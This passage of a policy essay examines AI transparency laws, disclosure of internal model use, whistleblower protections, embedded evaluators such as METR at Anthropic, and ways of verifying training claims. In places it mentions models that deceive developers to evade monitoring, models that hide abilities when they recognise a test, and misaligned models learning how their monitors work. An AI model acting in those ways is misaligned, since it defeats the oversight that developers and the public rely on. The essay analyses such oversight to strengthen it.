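Current law covers such models in other ways. The published framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to the change. If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, the developer must report the incident, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk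 of catastrophe. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to internal models.

The public sees almost none of this, because the summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Officials will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents once a year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are only a handful of large developers, these annual reports will have to be vague to hide which company had an incident.

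The laws are also vague about what the confidential summaries should contain. The EU's code is a little more specific, since it asks signatories to describe how they use a model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. But the EU's duties apply to models on its market, so a purely internal model may escape them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list:

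| Subject | Examples of what a developer would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing that goes to these models |
| Use | Which tasks the models do; whether they work unsteered for seconds, hours or days; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | What monitoring exists; whether staff have tried to make a model fool the monitors |
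| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

The list covers any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as writing training code, even if the public can also use the model. That seems right, because the danger depends on what the model can change and who is watching it, and a public release affects neither.

Some of these disclosures could cause harm. Reporting a sudden shift of computing power to internal research might alarm competitors into racing harder, and describing how the company uses its models could reveal how it trains them. Details of the safeguards might help attackers, or a misaligned model that learned how its own monitors work. Charnock and colleagues would mostly solve this by giving the public short summaries, sometimes after a delay, and giving regulators or trusted outsiders the rest.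 They admit that this can't protect a company from a regulator that dislikes what it finds, though that hardly harms the public.

The proposal would also require less new disclosure than it might seem, because companies already reveal some facts about how they use AI in their own work. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding model to monitor and debug training runs, and Anthropic has disclosed that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. But companies choose which facts to disclose, and they tend to choose flattering ones. It would be more useful to know how many changes to a frontier model's training go in without human review, though that number is less flattering.

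### Employees who know what to ask

Outsiders can only ask about what they suspect, so public reports and records requests won't uncover a company secret that no outsider has thought of, but an employee might reveal it.

SB 53 forbids developers to prevent certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, or to punish them for doing so. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. They must share these reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except with those accused in them.

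The burden of proof favours the employee. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Loomis had to meet the same demanding standard against the state in Wisconsin. Illinois's act has similar protections but leaves out this rule, and the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster. In the EU, a general directive on whistleblowers has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

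California's protections have large gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a hidden loyalty in a model would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The act also does not protect disclosures to journalists, so it would not have covered the employees who spoke to Axios about unreleased models in November. An employee who learned that the chief executive had kept a powerful model for personal use might struggle to show that this posed a danger as the act defines it.

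The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised, combined information about them each year. Limiting reports to officials makes sense for anything that could help an attacker, but if officials do nothing, the public may never learn that anyone warned them.

### The industry's objections

The first objection is cost. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. To spare startups, the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million, which legislators later raised to $500 million. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that her state's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls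 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had the bill brought into line with California's.

After those changes the objection is fairly weak. The companies still covered have over half a billion dollars in revenue, or could afford more than 10²⁶ operations of computing, and they can satisfy the rules on model reports with the system cards they already write. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic even supported the Illinois bill with its audits. Large companies can bear such costs more easily than a new competitor could, so their support doesn't prove that the law is good. Companies have a better complaint about having to file separately in several states, which a single federal standard would solve if it were at least as strict.

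Another objection is that the laws compel speech, which the First Amendment limits the government's power to do. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that a state may require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising, but courts have been more skeptical when a state requires opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, the social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

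A developer could argue that its assessment of catastrophic risk is also an opinion on a controversial subject. California could reply that it doesn't tell companies what to conclude, and that test results are facts about a product. The state's argument is strongest for test results and incident reports, and weaker for a company's published views on how much risk is acceptable. Confidential reports to a regulator also look less like forced public speech, so the requirement to file them might survive even if a court struck down some of the duties to publish.

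One argument for secrecy is that disclosure helps attackers. A reader of Transformer's article complained that everyone wants accountability without leaks to rivals and hostile states, but few people explain how to get it. The state laws offer an answer. They direct some information to the public and other information to the authorities, and they allow redactions even in what is published. They don't require anyone to publish weights, training code or a working attack.

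Confidential reports also create a smaller security problem. A state office that holds several developers' accounts of their internal risks is worth breaking into, because the accounts might reveal which unreleased models are most capable and where monitoring is weak. SB 53 limits access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, but an emergency agency may not be ready to keep out a foreign intelligence service. A developer can reduce the danger by leaving the most sensitive details out of its summaries, but officials then have less evidence to judge whether the summaries are true.

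## Letting outside inspectors see what the public cannot

An official who reads a developer's summary of its own risks has to take much of it on trust. An inspector working inside the company can check the summary against the original records and tell everyone else whether it is accurate, without the records leaving the building. This is the main compromise between publishing secrets and trusting the people who keep them. Anthropic began trying it on a larger scale in autumn 2026.

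Access that lets an inspector confirm that someone is keeping a promise usually also reveals information an opponent could exploit. Arms negotiators have long known this problem, which is called the transparency-security trade-off.

### Why countries rarely let inspectors in

Countries spend enormous sums on weapons, though rivals could often save money by agreeing to build fewer. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a country could dispel this fear by opening its bases to inspectors. According to the paper, countries refuse because inspectors would see more than whether the country is keeping the agreement.

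In their model, one country is tempted to arm and another wants to stop it. A deal works only if monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it. The deal also fails if monitoring reveals so much that the monitoring country would rather use the information to attack or build more weapons than keep the deal.

Suppose that a secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, that new weapons would be worth G to the cheat, and that a cheat who is found out loses a reward worth S. Monitoring detects a failed attempt with probability τ, and everyone notices a successful one. If one ignores the discount on future payoffs, the first requirement is

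[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the chance of being found out multiplied by the reward at stake, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. In an invented example where λ is 0.2, k is 0.5 and S is 3, monitoring has to catch at least 37.5% of failed attempts if the weapons are worth 10, and 79% if they are worth 15.

Suppose that any monitoring good enough to catch more than 60% would also show the other country exactly where to strike. In the first case, monitoring that catches between 37.5% and 60% supports a deal. In the second, no level of monitoring meets both requirements, so the two countries keep arming although both would be better off if they stopped. Without the trade-off, they could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, by making the monitoring as close to perfect as they needed.

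The trade-off is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or easy to disguise, and when it happens close to other secrets. Inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb material by visiting a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into weapons.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the US would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The most successful arms agreement between the world wars limited large warships, which countries could count through ordinary spying. Other causes contributed, and Iraq did plan to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. But Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three very different settings, whose arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

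Better technology does not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can improve the monitoring of an agreement, but that the information they collect can also give a country a military advantage.

### How an AI company differs from a country

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down, each would want evidence that the other was doing so. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, like the ban on producing bomb material, because frontier training needs large data centres that use a lot of electricity. A limit on improving the training method would be harder to check, more like the ban on assembling weapons. A few lines of code can make training much more efficient, and anyone checking for such changes would have to read the methods that a rival most wants to copy.

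In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspectors work for the rival. The model leaves out independent inspectors, who could read a company's code and tell the rival only whether the company had kept its promise. They could see far more than the company would show a competitor. But the rival and the public would have to trust the inspectors to be competent and honest, and the company would have to trust them not to leak.

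War on the Rocks applies the trade-off to AI agreements between countries, but warns against taking the comparison with arms treaties too far. Some arms treaties depend partly on rivals accepting that they are equals, whereas the winner of an AI race might keep a lasting monopoly. In the model, a larger prize means a larger G, so monitoring has to be more intrusive when the secrets are most valuable.

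### What each kind of access can establish

| What the inspector can use | What the inspector can establish | What the inspector may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A released model, by asking it questions | How it answers ordinary and hostile requests | Rare failures; everything about unreleased models |
| Unreleased models without safeguards, with their reasoning traces | What they can do at their most dangerous | Abilities that a model hides when it recognises a test |
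| The weights, with permission to experiment on them | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities | How the company trained the model, and how it uses it |
| Training records, code and computing logs | Whether the company trained the model as it says | Training runs that the company kept off the records |
| Logs of internal use and of the monitoring system | What models do inside the company, and what nobody is watching | Why managers accepted the gaps |
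| Staff, meetings and internal documents | Who knew about a problem, who objected and what managers decided | Anything that the staff agree to hide |

More access does not always mean more danger. Of the items in the table, weights are the most valuable to a thief, but an inspector can experiment on them using the company's own computers, without taking a copy. Interviews about who approved a decision can reveal a lot about how a company handles risk but very little that would help anyone build a model.

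Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company long before outsiders test the final version. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion still seems right, because questioning a model cannot establish how well the company supervises its models.

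The most detailed plan for such inspections comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and the way it makes safety decisions. They propose four levels of assurance:

- The first corresponds to the best practice of January 2026, when the plan appeared. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for every frontier developer.
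- The second gives auditors more confidential information, so that they depend less on the company's word. It is the near-term goal for the leading companies.
- The third and fourth go further, and at the fourth auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was yet feasible.

So even a company that met the near-term goal could fool its auditors about something important. The published conclusion should therefore state its level of assurance, so that readers know how much the auditors were able to check.

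Brundage and colleagues propose protecting secrets by showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises. An AI system could summarise anything too sensitive for even those people to read, though the auditors would then need a reason to trust the summary. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. Each conclusion would also list the conditions under which it expires, because a change to the model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

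### Proving a fact without showing the model

Some checks might not require a person to see the secrets. Suppose a developer has promised to train a model only on certain data. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and gives an inspector a cryptographic hash of each saved copy and of the data used in between. The hashes would expose any later attempt to swap the files. The inspector then picks some intervals at random, and a sealed computer repeats the training for each and checks that the result matches the saved weights. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 60 would expose the fraud about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60).

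A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for even the sealed computer. It is a mathematical way to show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Alternatively, a chip can sign a record of the program it ran, which an inspector can verify without reading the program's data.

These methods are at very different stages. Hashes are already widely used, but repeated training runs rarely match to the last digit, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences in which a developer might hide something. A zero-knowledge proof takes far more computing than the calculation it proves, so proving a whole frontier training run is not yet feasible. Manufacturers already sell chips that sign records, but researchers have broken the security of several designs using physical access to the chips, which a developer would also have.

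Even a perfect proof would cover only the run the developer chose to prove. It would not rule out a secret run elsewhere or show that the resulting model was safe. These methods suit narrow promises about data or computing power, and people still have to judge the rest.

### Evaluators move into Anthropic

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps towards slowing AI development. The first was embedded evaluators, the second was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third was worldwide coordination. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it whether or not others followed. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes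 work alongside a bank's employees.

On September 18 Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

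President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

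Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. But Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Although a voluntary pledge gives critics something to hold a company to, it does not let a judge or an official send in an inspector if the company changes its mind.

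Anthropic then opened its offices to METR, a non-profit that had already reviewed several of its risk reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR sent six people, and Anthropic gave them company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

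In November Amodei proposed turning the idea into law. His five principles for legislation were risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself without adequate checks, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and did not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, though he thinks even the best safety practices at Anthropic are still woefully inadequate.

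### What METR could tell the public

METR's first big result from inside Anthropic was an estimate of how fast the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

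METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's own capability index, gave 1.9 times, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

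Rivals and the public therefore learned roughly how fast Anthropic was moving, but not how to copy its work. Companies that agreed to slow down together would need someone to publish figures like these.

The inspectors also learned how close Anthropic thought AI was to doubling the speed of its research, which readers of its public documents could not have known. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." That matched its best guess, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version of the report was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. One of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

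METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI, aided by deep access, also found gaps. Inspectors can evidently catch things that companies leave out or miss.

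The public still has to take most of the acceleration result on trust. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, and METR published its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to say so, without which readers would not have known how much was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

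Anthropic said the redactions aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." As with the redactions in Anthropic's own reports, outsiders can't tell whether the company removed a given passage for safety or for profit, but METR has read the passage. METR could give an opinion on each important redaction in every embedded evaluation without giving away secrets, which would make it harder to pass off commercial redactions as safety measures.

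### Conclusions or evidence?

Evaluators disagree about what they should produce. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute and report on publicly. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

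Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about verification. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and no company makes public claims covering all the important questions. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. Companies could also learn from each other's safety methods, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

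The choice of approach should probably depend on how precise the claim is. An inspector can check a claim like "Our monitors cover every AI agent in the company" and report the result in one sentence. "The risk of losing control is low" depends on so many judgements that a one-sentence answer from METR is worth little more than one from Anthropic, except that METR has less to gain from it. METR's November 5 assessment was of the second kind, since its staff and Anthropic's were both unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Cotra's advice matters most in such cases, which are also where the redactions did the most damage.

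### Who picks and pays the inspectors

For now, the company being inspected chooses its inspectors and may also pay them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment for its assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse data.

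An inspector who takes no money from a company can still be too close to it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant generally should not audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

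The objection about staff is hard to dismiss. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is little more than half a year of one person's work, and Anthropic can produce new models within months. The objection about authority is also right, because Anthropic's commitment is voluntary. METR's record on independence is better than Gyges expected in September. METR has since published a disagreement with Anthropic, drawn attention to the difference between the private and public reports, and told readers how much evidence was missing. But none of this did Anthropic much harm. Independence would be properly tested if an evaluator who wanted to be invited back found that the company should delay a valuable model.

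Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards against capture. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies couldn't shop around for a friendly one, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. An official body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several contributors to the plan work for METR and Apollo, which might gain business from it, but the plan would also restrict how such groups operate.

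Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a government chooses a bank's supervisors, the law guarantees their access, and they can order the bank to change. None of this is true of embedded evaluators. Evaluators can tell the public more, though, because supervisors normally keep what they learn about a particular bank confidential. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, but there too the company will hire the auditor.

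### Does every inspector add a leak?

Each person who learns a secret might reveal it, but how much one more person matters depends on how many know it already. Suppose everyone with access has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year:

| People who already know | Chance of a leak | With six inspectors added |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 63.5% |

The rate is invented, but the pattern holds for any low rate. Adding six inspectors barely raises the risk of a leak when a thousand employees already share the secret, but raises it by nearly a third when only 20 people know it. A company therefore has a fair reason to show its most closely guarded methods to only one or two inspectors, but little reason to keep inspectors away from material that most of its engineers can read. If Kokotajlo's 10,000 outside researchers could all see the same secret, a leak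 would be almost certain at the same rate, so they should get access to models but not to the methods behind them.

Secrets that an evaluator keeps on its own computers can also be stolen. In August, METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier that year. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May others probed METR's systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A small non-profit that holds the secrets of several AI companies would be a tempting target. Evaluators can avoid much of this risk by working on the developer's own machines, as METR does at Anthropic.

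Evaluators who visit several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Employees who change jobs already do this, probably on a much larger scale. Giving another half-dozen people access adds a real risk, but a modest one compared with the value of what METR found. A company could reduce it further by requiring inspectors to leave their notes in the building when they take their conclusions out.

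### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Suppose inspectors conclude that using a new model inside a company carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, or 100 deaths on average. Someone waiting for a cure that the model might help find could think the risk is worth taking, while someone who expects no benefit could reasonably object. The inspectors' expertise would not make their preference more correct than either of these. Inspectors can establish the probability, or at least narrow it down, but people still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

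METR's agreement that Anthropic's risk was "low" combines an estimate, which METR is well qualified to make, with a standard for what counts as low, which nobody has asked the public about. Similarly, METR can measure whether AI development has become twice as fast, but its measurements can't show whether that is too fast. Someone would have to set the speed limit Amodei proposes before any inspector could check compliance with it.

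Anthropic says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability and that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility." That is a fair answer to the fear that the company will hide behind its inspectors, but it also means that the company still makes the decision. Amodei writes in his September essay that society must have a say in how people use this technology. Under the arrangement he set up, however, society hears the results and has no part in choosing the inspectors or the standard.

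The retired teacher who doubts a developer's claim about its newest model would be better off with an inspector inside the company, who could find out whether 1,000 clean tests were all the evidence it had, or whether a member of the safety staff had objected. METR could reply to the most common public objections in each of its reports, and Anthropic could agree to this without revealing any more secrets. Elected legislators would still need to pass a law to make the company act on those replies, and in that law they could also set the limit on acceptable risk.
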